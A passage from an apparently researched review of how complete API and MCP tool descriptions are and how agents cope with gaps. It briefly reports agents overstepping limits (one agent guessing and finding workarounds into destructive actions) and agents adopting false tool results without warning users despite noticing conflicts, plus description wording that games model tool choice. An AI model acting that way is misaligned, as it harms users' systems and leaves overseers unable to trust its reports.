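The results are odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome for one library by the odds for another. An outcome with probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). Compared with PyCrypto, Keyczar had an odds ratio of 0.10 for producing a working solution, but 24.5 for a working solution being secure. If half of PyCrypto's working solutions were secure, a ratio of 24.5 would mean that about 96% of Keyczar's were. The 24.5 estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.3 to 95.4, because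 Keyczar's users produced only 23 working solutions, of which 18 were secure.

A library can be safer without being as hard to use as Keyczar. With `cryptography.io`, which has a simple interface and better documentation, programmers got 89.5% of the simpler encryption tasks to work, and the odds ratio for security was 19.3. This advantage almost disappeared on the harder tasks, which included checking certificates. The researchers suspect this was because those tasks required the library's lower-level "hazmat" layer, which leaves more choices to the programmer.

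In 78 of 396 working solutions (19.7%), the programmers believed that they had written secure code when they had not. Experience with Python had no clear effect on security.

This experiment cannot fully separate the effects of library design from those of documentation, because each library came with its own documentation. Many of the 1,571 people who agreed to take part also gave up, especially those using the hardest libraries. Even so, the results resemble those of the Android experiment. Good documentation and examples to copy made code more likely to work, but whether the code was secure depended more on which choices the programmer had to make.

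Programmers may also overlook rules that are in the documentation. Monperrus and colleagues cite a tool that Dekel and James Herbsleb built to make programmers more aware of directives. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) modified the PyCrypto library so that a program using one of its weak options displays a warning. The warning includes the line of code responsible, a description of the danger, and usually a secure replacement to copy. PyCrypto's documentation described an outdated encryption method as secure and did not warn about an insecure default setting.

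In an online experiment with 53 experienced Python programmers, 73% of those who were warned about their insecure code fixed it. Unlike a sentence in a manual, the warning appeared only when someone had made the mistake, gave its exact location, and offered a solution. The researchers considered the warning never to be a false alarm, since an insecure option remains insecure even if a programmer chooses it on purpose. Warnings about deletion are harder to design because most deletions are what the user wants.

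### How often programmers misuse APIs

Misuse is common in at least some kinds of released software. In their study of the five libraries, Acar and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 11,000 Android apps that use cryptography, in which nearly 90% contained at least one of six common errors. This per-app rate does not show how likely any single call is to be wrong, since an app may make hundreds of correct calls and one bad one.

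Measuring the overall rate of API misuse would require a reliable way to find misuse in large amounts of code. Amann, Nguyen and Nadi (2017), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors*, tested programs that look for misuse in code without running it. The detectors had very low precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of all misuses found), mainly because they treated the most frequent way of using a function as correct and any other way as misuse.

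That assumption can be wrong about both unusual and common calls. An unusual call may be right for an unusual situation, and if most programmers accept an insecure default, the few who change it will look like the ones making a mistake. Misuse is easier to study in cryptography because experts can list the dangerous choices in advance, whereas a company's internal functions have no comparable list.

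Some newer detectors learn from corrections. *Detecting and Fixing API Misuses of Data Science Libraries* describes one for two machine-learning libraries. A language model first extracts rules from 600 examples of code before and after someone fixed a misuse. To check new code, the model summarises it, and the system retrieves the four closest rules. A detector like this can find a mistake that most programmers make, but only if someone has already corrected that mistake before.

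### Code written by language models

Language models learn to write code from large amounts of existing code, including its mistakes. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026) cites an earlier study in which about 70% of generated samples misused a Java security API, including every sample for some tasks. All the tasks involved security functions, which are easy to get wrong, so 70% is not an estimate for generated code in general. Newer models may also do better.

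The 2026 study covers 23,760 programs by two models and tests whether relevant information helps them avoid API misuse. Before a model wrote its code, a retrieval system could give it passages from a collection of API documentation, official guides, security advice, secure examples and known patterns of misuse. The researchers removed programs that failed basic validity checks and examined the rest with an automatic detector and by hand. Dense retrieval, which selects passages by similarity of meaning rather than by shared words, substantially reduced the misuse they detected in both models' code.

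This suggests that better documentation may help, because the models evidently used the information they received. But the collection contained much more than ordinary reference entries, and it covered Java's standard security functions, on which experts have published advice for years. A company with an undocumented refund function has no such collection to retrieve from. The result also covers only programs that passed the validity checks, so lower misuse does not by itself show how many usable and secure programs each method produced.

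### From programmers to agents

A programmer typically writes a call once, tries it on test data, perhaps shows it to a colleague, and releases it weeks later. The released program then makes the same call thousands of times. An agent chooses a tool and its arguments for each task, and the call may take effect within seconds. This difference is sometimes small, since an agent that writes ordinary code can test it, and a programmer with production credentials can drop a live database from the command line, as azarapersi did.

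The findings about missing content probably carry over best to tool descriptions, since they concern the documentation itself. Many tools are thin layers over existing APIs, and their developers may copy the old documentation or write new descriptions with the same habits. Hasan and colleagues found a high rate of defects in tool descriptions, which is consistent with this. However, we can't infer how often today's descriptions omit a particular fact from studies of Java documentation from around 2010.

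Testing catches some errors far more reliably than others. Programmers quickly learn from testing that a function rejects null, and an agent learns the same thing from an error message, usually without doing harm. Testing gave the participants in the security experiments little protection because their insecure code worked. They also had no colleague to ask, and the Android participants had strict limits on time and, in most groups, on sources. These conditions are close to an agent's, so the results are relevant to silent errors, such as using a production credential where a narrower one would do, although the exact percentages will not transfer.

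The IBM surveys are a weaker guide to the problems agents face. Respondents judged a problem by how much time they lost to it, and they sometimes avoided it by switching to another API. An agent often has only one tool for a job, and it may guess at missing information instead of stopping, as PocketOS's agent apparently did. Problems could therefore rank quite differently for agents. An obviously incomplete entry might frustrate a programmer most, but an agent could do more damage with a plausible entry that omits the unit.

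PyCrypto displayed Gorski and colleagues' warnings when the program ran, and participants could then correct their code and run it again. Encrypting test data badly does no harm, but a warning that arrives with the result of `volumeDelete` is too late. To have a similar effect, the tool would have to hold the call until the agent or its user had responded to the warning.

Removing dangerous options should help agents as well as programmers, because it works even if nobody reads the documentation. However, Keyczar and another of the simplified libraries did not directly support certificate checks, so participants either found a workaround or failed the task. An agent with command-line access can also look for workarounds, as PocketOS's agent did.

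## How complete are the tool descriptions that agents receive?

Hasan and colleagues found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions of 856 tools, which they collected from 103 MCP servers used in earlier benchmark studies. Organisations such as PayPal, GitHub and Microsoft maintain 23 of these servers, and the open-source community maintains the other 80. The researchers asked each running server for its list of tools, as an agent's application would, so they scored the text that a model receives. They published the audit in February 2026. *97% of MCP Tool Descriptions Are Broken* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that they revised it in May without changing the main figures.

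### Six components and a five-point scale

Hasan and colleagues identified six components of a good tool description by combining Anthropic's guidance with 15 other sources, including tutorials, forum discussions and research papers.

| Component | What the description should provide | Tools that fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Known constraints and cases in which the tool fails | 89.8% |
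| Usage guidance | When and how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Parameter explanation | What each input means, beyond its type | 84.3% |
| Length and completeness | At least three or four sentences, and more for a complex tool | 79.1% |
| Examples | One or more cases of correct use | 77.9% |
| Purpose | What the tool does | 56% |

Three language models from different companies scored each component of each description from 1 to 5. A score of 3 is the minimum acceptable. For purpose, 1 means that the explanation is missing or unclear, 3 means that it is basic and lacks detail about behaviour or output, and 5 means that it precisely covers the tool's function, behaviour and returned data. A component counts as defective if

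(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃) / 3 < 3,

where *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the three models' scores. The tool `airbnb_search` received 3, 2 and 3 for purpose. Its average of 2.7 put it among the tools with an unclear purpose, although two of the three models considered its purpose adequate.

Other descriptions are thin, even on servers from well-known companies. PayPal's official server describes `create_invoice` as "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." An agent cannot tell from this whether the call also sends the invoice to the customer. Official and community servers did not differ significantly on any component, though with only 23 official servers, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

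Descriptions that are good in one way tend to be good in others. Of the 376 tools whose descriptions made their purpose clear, only 89 also had adequate usage guidance, but 64 of those 89 stated their limitations adequately too. Only 25 tools had descriptions with no defects.

Of the six components, limitations come closest to tacit operational knowledge. Only two of the 15 additional sources of advice to developers recommended stating a tool's limitations, while nine recommended stating its purpose. Developers who follow typical advice could therefore write a clear description and still leave out what can go wrong.

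### What a low score can and cannot show

The three models largely agreed. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, their agreement was between 0.76 and 0.90 for five components and 0.62 for examples. This shows that different models apply the rubric similarly, but not that low-scoring descriptions cause wrong calls. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 3 is subjective.

The 97.1% also depends on how many components the rubric includes, because a tool is counted if it fails any one of them. A one-sentence description of a tool that returns the current time would probably fail on length, examples and limitations, yet an agent would have little trouble using the tool. Tiwari notes that many defects are harmless on a server with few tools that do different things. When Hasan and colleagues repaired descriptions, agents' success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points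 but fell in a sixth of the combinations of model and task area. A low score is therefore at best a rough guide to whether an agent will fail.

The rubric can also miss serious omissions. The scoring models had no access to the tool's code or to the people who run it, so they could detect that a description mentioned no limitations, but not which limitation was missing. If the shop's developers added to the `issue_refund` description that the tool works only for orders from the last 90 days, the score for limitations might rise above the threshold. The description would still leave out that the amount is in cents and that a second call pays the customer again.

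The sample may also be out of date. Hasan and colleagues took it from benchmarks available in August 2025. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) counted 33,319 code repositories related to MCP and found that the number of new ones peaked in March 2026. Companies' internal tools, which models know least about, are mostly absent from such samples.

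### A larger audit that also reads the code

*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) covers 10,831 MCP servers. The researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to compare each description with the tool's code and list any problems. The model grouped similar problems, and the researchers arranged the resulting 18 categories under four headings: accuracy, functionality, completeness and conciseness. The table shows half of the categories.

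| Defect category | Heading | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tool name | Functionality | 7,894 |
| Confusing account of what the tool does | Functionality | 3,572 |
| Wrong meaning given for a parameter | Accuracy | 3,449 |
| No description of the returned values | Completeness | 3,093 |
| No conditions for using the tool | Functionality | 2,972 |
| No description of a parameter | Completeness | 1,285 |
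| Behaviour in the code that the description omits | Accuracy | 931 |
| Missing side effects | Completeness | 773 |
| Described behaviour that the code lacks | Accuracy | 572 |

Wang and colleagues report repeated tool names on 73% of the servers, but they refer to their counts as cases, instances and tools in different places, so percentages for the other categories are uncertain. Repeated names are the most common defect but the least relevant to missing knowledge. Many developers choose a generic name such as `read_file`, which causes no difficulty on a single server with one such tool but can confuse an agent connected to several servers that use it.

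A wrong parameter description is more worrying than a missing one. An agent that isn't told the unit of an amount might look for a clue in an earlier order, but an agent wrongly told that the amount is in dollars has no reason to look.

The two audits differ greatly on how often descriptions omit guidance about when to use a tool. Hasan and colleagues found inadequate guidance in 89.3% of tools. Wang and colleagues found 2,972 cases, which would affect at most about 27% of servers, if each case came from a different one. The difference in methods probably explains much of the gap. Hasan and colleagues had models score usage guidance for every tool, whereas Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini report whatever problems it found. Their count of 773 missing side effects may be too low for the same reason, particularly if a side effect occurs in code far from the tool's own function.

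### Do agents prefer complete descriptions?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the quality of a description affects which tool a model chooses. They had GPT-4o mini choose between tools with the same code but different descriptions. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers and started a new session for each request, so the model couldn't rely on a familiar name or an earlier choice.

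One experiment used ten types of server and 1,000 requests, ranging from vague to fully specified. A good account of what the tool does and when to use it raised the selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%. Good accuracy raised the rate by 8.8 percentage points and good completeness by 5.9. In a second experiment, a server that met the whole standard competed with others that did the same job. The model selected it 72% of the time, compared with a baseline of 20%, the rate expected if five servers had equal chances.

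These results give developers a commercial reason to improve their descriptions, but they are not evidence of fewer mistakes, because the competing servers did the same thing and the model's choice between them didn't affect the outcome. Wording can also attract a model without making the description more informative. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, found that some edits to a description drastically increase how often models use the tool, so a developer could win the competition by exaggerating.

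Competition between tools might even discourage warnings. A model may prefer a refund tool described only as refunding orders quickly to one whose description warns that payments are final and need a manager's approval. The completeness result can't show whether this happens, because Wang and colleagues varied side effects together with parameters and returned values. An experiment that added only a warning would show whether it makes models less likely to choose a tool.

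### Descriptions made from text for programmers

Some descriptions are incomplete because developers reuse text that they wrote for people. If a developer leaves out a tool description, MCP's Python toolkit uses the function's docstring instead, which is a comment that explains the function to programmers reading its code. Those programmers can check the code for details that the docstring omits, but the agent can't see the code.

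If there is no docstring either, the agent gets only a name and a schema. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no description for 2,170 (11.3%) of the 19,200 Python tools they extracted. They suspect that some developers do not understand where the toolkit gets its descriptions.

Developers can also convert a whole API into tools at once. Many companies describe their web APIs in OpenAPI, a machine-readable format that lists each operation, its parameters and usually a short explanation. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri et al., 2025) presents AutoMCP, a program that turns such a file into an MCP server. Its basic version makes one tool from each operation and takes all operational details, such as the parameters and the login method, from the file.

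Tool descriptions converted from API documentation keep every gap in the original. An OpenAPI file describes operations one by one, and companies often explain how to combine them in a separate guide. A programmer may learn from a tutorial to run a backup before a migration, but a converter that reads only the OpenAPI file will miss that rule. If someone had converted Railway's reference page on volumes in April, the deletion tool's description would have contained only that page's single sentence about deletion.

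The extended version of AutoMCP repairs errors in the specification, removes some tools and groups others. *DADL* (2026), a paper on another way of describing tools, reports that automated repair raised AutoMCP's success rate from 76% to 94.2%. Repair evidently makes more of the generated tools work, but a deletion tool can work even if its description doesn't say what it destroys.

Servers from established organisations often have the same structure. Chidambaram and colleagues summarise Mastouri and colleagues' analysis of 116 official MCP servers, 89% of which relied at least partly on an existing web API. Bare wrappers, which only pass the agent's request to the API, made up 92% of the tools. Such a wrapper does not check the amount of a refund or pause before a deletion, so the agent has to make the judgements that the API's designers left to programmers.

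The same servers offered a median of 19% of the available operations. Fewer tools take up less of the model's context, and a developer can leave out dangerous ones. But the selection may also omit the operation an agent needs to check or undo its work. For example, an agent that can delete a project but not list its backups cannot tell whether the deletion is recoverable.

### When the description does not match the code

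*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 13% of MCP servers have substantial mismatches between description and code. Their program, MCPDiff, traces how functions in a server's code call one another. A language model then summarises the features it finds in the code and in the project's descriptive files, and the program calculates how much of the code's functionality the files cover.

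Of 10,240 servers, 5,303 matched fully and 3,544 had coverage of at least 80%. Another 1,079 had coverage between 40% and 80%, and 314 were below 40%. The last two groups make up 13.6% of the sample.

However, the descriptive files are mainly READMEs, which introduce a project, and manifests, which list basic facts about a software package. An agent normally receives each tool's own description instead. The 13% therefore indicates how often a person who installs a server would get an incomplete picture of what it can do. For example, the documentation of `longport-mcp`, a server for a trading service, does not mention that the server can submit and cancel orders. An agent might see `submit_order` in its list of tools, but the person who installed the server might not know that the agent can now trade. Crane similarly did not know that a token made for managing web domains could delete a database.

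Popular projects were less likely to match their documentation fully. Among servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars, 53.5% matched fully, compared with 29.1% of those with 1,000 to 9,999 stars. This may be because larger projects have more features than a README can list. None of the 19 most popular servers fell into the lowest group.

Shi and colleagues compared the code with the text that agents do receive. They treat a tool as a pair (*D*, *C*), where *D* is its name, schema and description, and *C* is its code. A mismatch exists if

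Φ<sub>claim</sub> ≠ Φ<sub>act</sub> or Ψ<sub>act</sub> ⊄ Ψ<sub>claim</sub>.

Here Φ is what the tool does for its caller and Ψ is the set of its effects on its surroundings, each as claimed in *D* and as produced by *C*. The first condition covers tools that do more than, less than or something different from what is described, as well as descriptions too vague to establish what the tool does. The second covers undeclared side effects, such as changing a file's permissions, sending data to an outside service or using a lot of storage.

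Their detector asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 two separate questions about each tool: whether the description is consistent with the code, and whether it is inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third prompt asks the model to weigh the reasons and decide. The researchers checked the detector by hand on 400 tools. Asking only about consistency found 47.2% of the real mismatches. Asking only about inconsistency found all of them, but about a fifth of the alarms were false. This is a reason for caution about any audit that relies on a model's judgement, because rewording the question can double the number of defects found.

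The full detector flagged 1,907 of the 17,030 tools that had both a usable description and code, or 11.2%. At least one flagged tool appeared on 35% of the servers. The true share may be somewhat higher. In the manual check, 8 of 200 flagged tools turned out to be consistent, and 5 of 200 unflagged tools turned out to be mismatched. Applying both error rates to the whole set gives

0.96 × 1,907 + 0.025 × 15,123 ≈ 2,200 tools,

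or roughly one in eight. This estimate is rough because its second term rests on only five missed cases.

Overclaiming was the most common type, accounting for 35.4% of the flagged tools. Some overclaims only waste an agent's time, but others describe a safeguard that does not exist. According to its description, one tool for a cryptocurrency exchange requires the user to approve an order at a confirmation prompt, but its code submits the order immediately. An agent that reads this description carefully might call the tool because it expects the user to have the final say. Another tool is described as running database queries "safely", but it accepts any command and makes the changes permanent.

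A false assurance like this can be worse than no information. If the exchange tool's description didn't mention approval, a cautious agent might ask the user first, but the description as written gives it a reason not to. Railway's grace period could mislead people in the same way, because it did not cover deletions through the API.

Of the flagged tools, 24.8% (about 470) had undeclared side effects. One is described as converting PDF files locally but uploads them to an outside service. Another is described only as saving code to a file but also changes the file's permissions.

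Even so, the 11.2% leaves out much of the knowledge that matters for safe use. The description "Refunds an order" would probably pass this test, because the code does refund an order. It omits the unit of the amount, the effect of a retry and the approval rule, but none of these contradicts it. Facts about a particular installation, such as which database a credential opens, are not in the code.

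Some mismatches arise when developers change the code without updating the description. Railway's unrevised sentence about permanent deletion is a clear example. Other mismatches arise when developers describe features they planned but never built. A single snapshot can't show how common each cause is, because that would require comparing successive versions of the same tool.

Servers with three or more mismatched tools made up 8.3% of the sample but contained 60.3% of the mismatches. When a server had several mismatches, most were of the same type, which suggests that developers repeat a habit or copy a template. An agent's risk therefore depends heavily on which servers its user has connected.

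### Finding gaps by running the tool

Ordinary software tests are poor at catching incomplete tool descriptions. Tiwari, who develops a testing service for MCP servers, points out that a tester who calls a tool directly has already chosen the tool and its arguments. An agent has to make those choices from the description. Every direct test can pass even if agents regularly choose the wrong tool.

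*ToolFuzz*, by Milev and colleagues (2025), starts from a user's request instead. It combines a language model that writes requests with fuzzing, a testing method that tries many varied inputs until something breaks. It looks for requests that make a tool fail with an error or lead the agent to a wrong answer. For example, if a map-search tool rejects searches of more than 100 characters but its documentation omits the limit, a request that leads to a longer search will fail and reveal the gap. The researchers tested 32 tools from LangChain, a popular library for building agents, and 35 custom tools. They found that documentation could be under-specified, over-specified or ill-specified, which roughly means that it contained too little, too much or the wrong information. Many of the public tools had under-specified documentation.

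A failing request is stronger evidence than a low rubric score because it shows that a gap in the documentation can affect the result. But such testing works best for tools that are safe to call repeatedly. Tiwari's service needs calls that succeed, so testing a tool named `delete_record` would delete a record. The service therefore treats every tool without safety annotations as destructive and skips it by default. A developer can test such tools on a disposable copy of the system, but a refund in a test account does not show whether a real one can be reversed.

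## Can agents work out what the documentation omits?

An agent about to call `issue_refund` could try to find out whether amounts are in cents by recalling how payment services usually work, but its training contains nothing about this shop's internal function. It could try to infer the unit from the function's name and schema, but the word `amount` doesn't specify one. It could make a call and look at the result, but that would move real money. It could also ask someone, but it must first notice that the unit is unclear, and someone who knows the answer must be available.

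### What models recall

One way to test a model's recall is to have it write its own instructions before a task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can open when they seem relevant. A skill usually covers a procedure rather than a single tool, but it can hold much of what tool descriptions omit, such as the standard method for a job and its common pitfalls. The benchmark has 87 tasks from fields such as finance, science and software engineering, and a program checks each result.

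Skills curated by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. For three combinations, the researchers also tested skills the model wrote. One session inspected the task and its files and wrote the skills without solving the task. A fresh session then used those skills to attempt it.

| Model | No skills | Skills by the model | Skills curated by people |
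|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three did worse with their own skills than with none. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports an average loss of only 1.3 percentage points on an earlier version of the benchmark. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but neither version shows a benefit.

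Poor recall explains only part of this result. Li and colleagues examined a small set of runs with extreme differences between conditions. In ten of them, the agent never opened the skills. In another, the agent used up the session writing the skill before it had produced an answer.

Agents that did use a self-written skill sometimes repeated a mistake that the skill stated as fact. One task was to calculate the mass of a scanned object. The model's skill called it a "critical gotcha" that the coordinates were in millimetres, and both runs that relied on it were wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-curated skill warned against this assumption. Ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the check to accept the millimetre reading too, so the task may have left the unit unclear. If so, the model had written down a guess as a rule, much like an agent that decides `amount`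 must be in dollars.

Models also fail to use knowledge they probably have. In a task about flood risk, the curated skill named the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequencies and explained how to apply it. With the skill, the success rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%. The method is public and well established, so it was very likely in the training data of most of the models, but without the skill they tried cruder approaches. A developer therefore cannot safely omit a fact from a tool description just because a model could state it if asked.

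Curated skills helped most in natural science, adding 28.8 points, compared with 11.6 in software engineering. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to how well training covers a field. They also found that skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because the prescribed procedure was more involved than the task required.

### What models infer from names

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents depend on meaningful names. Its simulated computer system has 28 functions for jobs such as listing files and testing network connections. The researchers kept the ordinary names in a control condition, and in a scrambled condition they replaced the names of functions, parameters and output fields, along with the words for success and failure, with random labels such as `fn_3d8a`. An agent had to solve five tasks in a row, with at most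 100 actions for each.

On average, the 15 models completed all five tasks in 93% of episodes with ordinary names and 32% with random labels. Most agents evidently get much of what they know about a tool from names.

A misleading name such as `prisma migrate diff` can therefore cause a lot of damage. Even accurate names usually describe a tool's purpose but not its hazards. The name `volumeDelete` shows that a volume will be deleted, but not that its backups will be too.

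### Learning a tool by using it

Trial and error works best when a wrong call fails harmlessly with a clear message. ToolSandbox, a benchmark that Jiarui Lu and colleagues at Apple published in 2024, includes many such cases. In its simulated phone, an agent cannot send a message while mobile service is off, and it cannot turn the service on while the phone is in low-battery mode. The agent has to discover these hidden preconditions from errors and satisfy them in the right order. Such tasks were difficult even for the strongest models of 2024.

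Several methods turn trial calls into written documentation, so that an agent does not have to rediscover the same facts on every task. Play2Prompt, by Fang and colleagues (2025), tests each tool separately until it has examples of valid calls, then revises the documentation based on the errors. DRAFT, by Qu and colleagues (2024), also tests tools on invented requests and rewrites their documentation from the results. Hallinan and colleagues object that testing tools one at a time misses facts that appear only when an agent uses several together. For example, a backup tool and a migration tool may both work when tested separately, but those tests would not show that the backup must come first.

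Their own method, ToolObserver, learns from attempts at whole tasks. If the same tools will be used again, it works as follows:

1. An agent attempts a set of training tasks with the current descriptions, which may be empty, and the system keeps the execution traces.
2. A second model, the editor, reads the traces in batches of ten, together with the correct answers or a score, and proposes new descriptions.
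3. The editor compares the proposals from all batches and keeps the patterns that several of them support.
4. The agent tries again with the new descriptions, for up to three rounds.

When the agent first encounters a tool during a real task, the editor works from that task alone, without seeing the correct answer. It stops when it finds nothing to change or after ten rounds.

Hallinan and colleagues tested the method in the three environments of OpaqueToolsBench. The first consists of 150 simple requests, such as looking up the weather, with two to four functions available for each. The researchers gave the functions labels such as `function_1` and removed all other information, or left only the descriptions or only the parameter names.

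In the second environment, the agent plays chess by choosing which of several tools will make each move. One version has four tools that each play strongly in one phase of the game and at random in the others. Another has three tools that play at different strengths. The tools look identical to the agent.

In the third, the agent answers difficult questions with nine search tools that cover different parts of a document collection. One version adds a tenth tool that covers the whole collection. The agent does not know which tool covers what.

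The table gives results for GPT-5. The last column shows how much of the gap between poor and full documentation ToolObserver closed, calculated as (learned − poor) / (full − poor).

| Setting and measure | Poor documentation | Learned by ToolObserver | Full documentation | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls without parameter names: correct calls | 0% | 86% | 95% | 91% |
| Chess, four phases: best tool chosen | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% | 41% |
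| Chess, three strengths: best tool chosen | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% | 6% |
| Nine search tools: correct answers | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% | 86% |
| Ten search tools: correct answers | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% | 5% |

In the first row, the agent had accurate descriptions but kept calling functions without arguments until it learned what they required. When the agent had only the labels, ToolObserver reached 80%, compared with 44% for Play2Prompt. Parameter names alone helped a great deal. With them, a method called EasyTool, which rewrites existing text without making trial calls, got 75% of calls right.

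Hallinan and colleagues report that ToolObserver outperformed existing methods by 18.6% on average. In the function-call tasks, its exploration used 3.5 to 7.5 times fewer tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) than Play2Prompt's. Play2Prompt tests every tool in advance, which took about 1.7 million tokens in the hardest setting. However, EasyTool did better than ToolObserver with the smaller GPT-5-mini and nine search tools.

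The average combines very different results for different kinds of knowledge. Trying the tools revealed most of the rules for forming a valid call, because breaking them produces an error. It revealed much less about which chess tool was strongest, since a single move from a weak player can look much like one from a strong player. Play2Prompt's descriptions of the chess tools are similarly uneven. They explain the notation for board positions in detail, but the only hint that a tool is good in just one phase of the game is the alias `endgame_specialist` in one description.

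ToolObserver also learned some things that are false. In its final description, it calls the tool that plays well only in openings best in bad or simplified positions, "especially endgames". In endgames, this tool actually plays random legal moves. ToolObserver gave each of the three tools that differ only in strength an elaborate description of a playing style. An agent or developer reading these descriptions could not tell them from accurate ones.

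Even so, the agent chose the right phase tool more often with the learned descriptions than without them, so better task results are weak evidence that the documentation is true. Similarly, in the function-call tasks, when GPT-5 started with only labels, the agent got 80% of calls right, although the learned text scored 0.44 for similarity to the original documentation, where 1 means identical meaning.

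Trials can also improve the skills that models write. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent examined runs that used a skill, revised the skill, tested the new version, and submitted it to a separate reviewer. GPT-6 Luna's success rate on 83 SkillsBench tasks was 45.5% without skills, 42.9% with skills it wrote without trials, 56.4% with skills curated by people, and 60.7% with the revised skills. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that SkillsBench has changed its tasks between versions, so these figures can be compared with one another but not with those of Li and colleagues.

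People's skills remained well ahead in cybersecurity, at 68.6% against 51.4%, and in finance and natural science. The method needs a program that can score each attempt reliably. A program can check whether a customer received a $40 refund, but it can check whether a manager should have approved the payment only if someone has already written the approval rule into it.

### What trial cannot teach safely

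None of the 28 functions in ScrambleToolBench changes anything, so a wrong guess costs the agent an action and does no other harm. The agents explored accordingly. In one set of runs with random labels, Claude Sonnet 5 had successfully used an average of 21.9 of the 28 functions by the end of the first task, which required only four. If one of the 28 had deleted a disk, and the agent had been as likely to try it as any other, the chance that it would have run it is

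21.9 / 28 ≈ 78%.

An agent that could see the name `delete_disk` would presumably be more careful. The figure applies to hazards that the name does not reveal.

OpaqueToolsBench instructs agents that are unsure what a function does to guess and try plausible arguments, because "It is better to experiment than to fail to respond." This advice is reasonable for a weather lookup but terrible for `delete_project`, where a wrong guess could delete the wrong project.

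To learn from its own experience that a deletion is final, an agent has to delete something. It can do this harmlessly in a test copy, or use a dry run, which previews a call without carrying it out. But the copy has to handle deletions the same way the real system does. For example, an agent that practiced in Railway's dashboard would have learned that customers could undo a deletion, but at the time they couldn't undo deletions made through the API.

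An agent cannot discover some side effects by using a tool, however many times it tries. Suppose two versions of a PDF converter return the same result for every file, but one also uploads the file to an outside service. The model's next output depends on the tool's name, documentation, parameters and result, which are all identical for the two versions, so the agent cannot tell them apart by calling the converter. It would need another source of evidence, such as a log of network traffic, and a reason to look there.

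ToolObserver's instructions make such omissions more likely. For function calls, they allow the editor to treat a description as accurate if the call succeeded and produced the expected output. They require a new description to cover the function's purpose, inputs, results and correct use, but do not mention side effects, reversibility or retries. After a successful `issue_refund` call, an editor could follow these instructions and still omit that a second call pays the customer again.

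The editor would probably also discard rare hazards. When it combines batches of chess games, it has instructions to treat a behaviour that only one or two batches mention as probable noise. This helps to remove accidental patterns, but a fault that charges a customer twice in one of a thousand payments would look like one.

A tool's feedback can also be wrong. *When Tool Documentation Falls Short*, a blog post by Samaya AI, where Hallinan did this research, gives the example of a financial data service that appears to supply live prices but is an hour behind. Every call succeeds and returns a believable number, so an agent could use the service for months without discovering the delay.

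*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) created a similar problem by modifying an airline booking tool so that it reported a reservation change as successful without saving it. The agent could discover this only by reading the reservation again. The study also tested three other kinds of false information, such as a wrong return date. Across all four kinds, there were 44 runs in which the agent relied on the false information and also received evidence against it at some point. In 27 of them, the evidence arrived only after the agent had first used that information. In the other 17, the agent had the evidence in time but relied on the false information anyway.

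Agents often accept false tool results even when they could have found the right answer on their own. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, using web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran calculations. They replaced correct results with plausible false ones. On average, agents repeated the false content in 68.0% of cases for search, 40.1% for summaries and 35.5% for calculations.

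Four OpenAI models solved between 85% and 94% of arithmetic problems without any tool. When a tool returned a false number, they adopted it on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve unaided. In a comparison of six models, agents adopted 40.2% of false results that came from a tool, but only 1.8% when the same output was presented as information from the user. The two situations differed in other ways too, but agents seem to place unusual trust in tool output. An agent that accepts a false result may also write it into the documentation for the next agent.

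Telling agents to check conflicting results with further calls reduced adoption from 40.2% to 30.4% for calculations, but only from 75.4% to 70.0% for search.

### Asking someone

Asking is often the safest way for an agent to fill a gap, and for some facts it is the only way. An agent can't learn by trial and error who may approve a refund if the code doesn't enforce the rule. If a $300 refund went through, the agent could wrongly conclude that it had permission to issue it.

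The main benchmarks of learning by trial give little evidence about whether agents would ask for missing information. In ScrambleToolBench, no one is available to answer questions. In the function-call tasks of OpaqueToolsBench, the agent is instructed to respond to every request by calling a tool, so it can't ask first without breaking its instructions.

There is indirect evidence that agents do not tell users about their doubts. Yang and colleagues found that when agents adopted a false result from search or the calculation program, they warned the user in only 4.2% of final answers. The agents had often noticed a problem. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they adopted a false calculation. If an agent does not report a contradiction it has noticed, it seems unlikely to ask about a unit that only might be wrong.

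The person the agent talks to may also lack the answer. Crane did not know that the token could delete volumes, and Grigorev did not notice that the agent had replaced the state file. The shop's refund agent is in a worse position because it talks to a customer, who does not know whether `issue_refund` takes amounts in cents and should not decide whether a payment needs a manager's approval. Asking works only if the developer gives the agent a way to reach staff who know the system.

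### Do newer models need less documentation?

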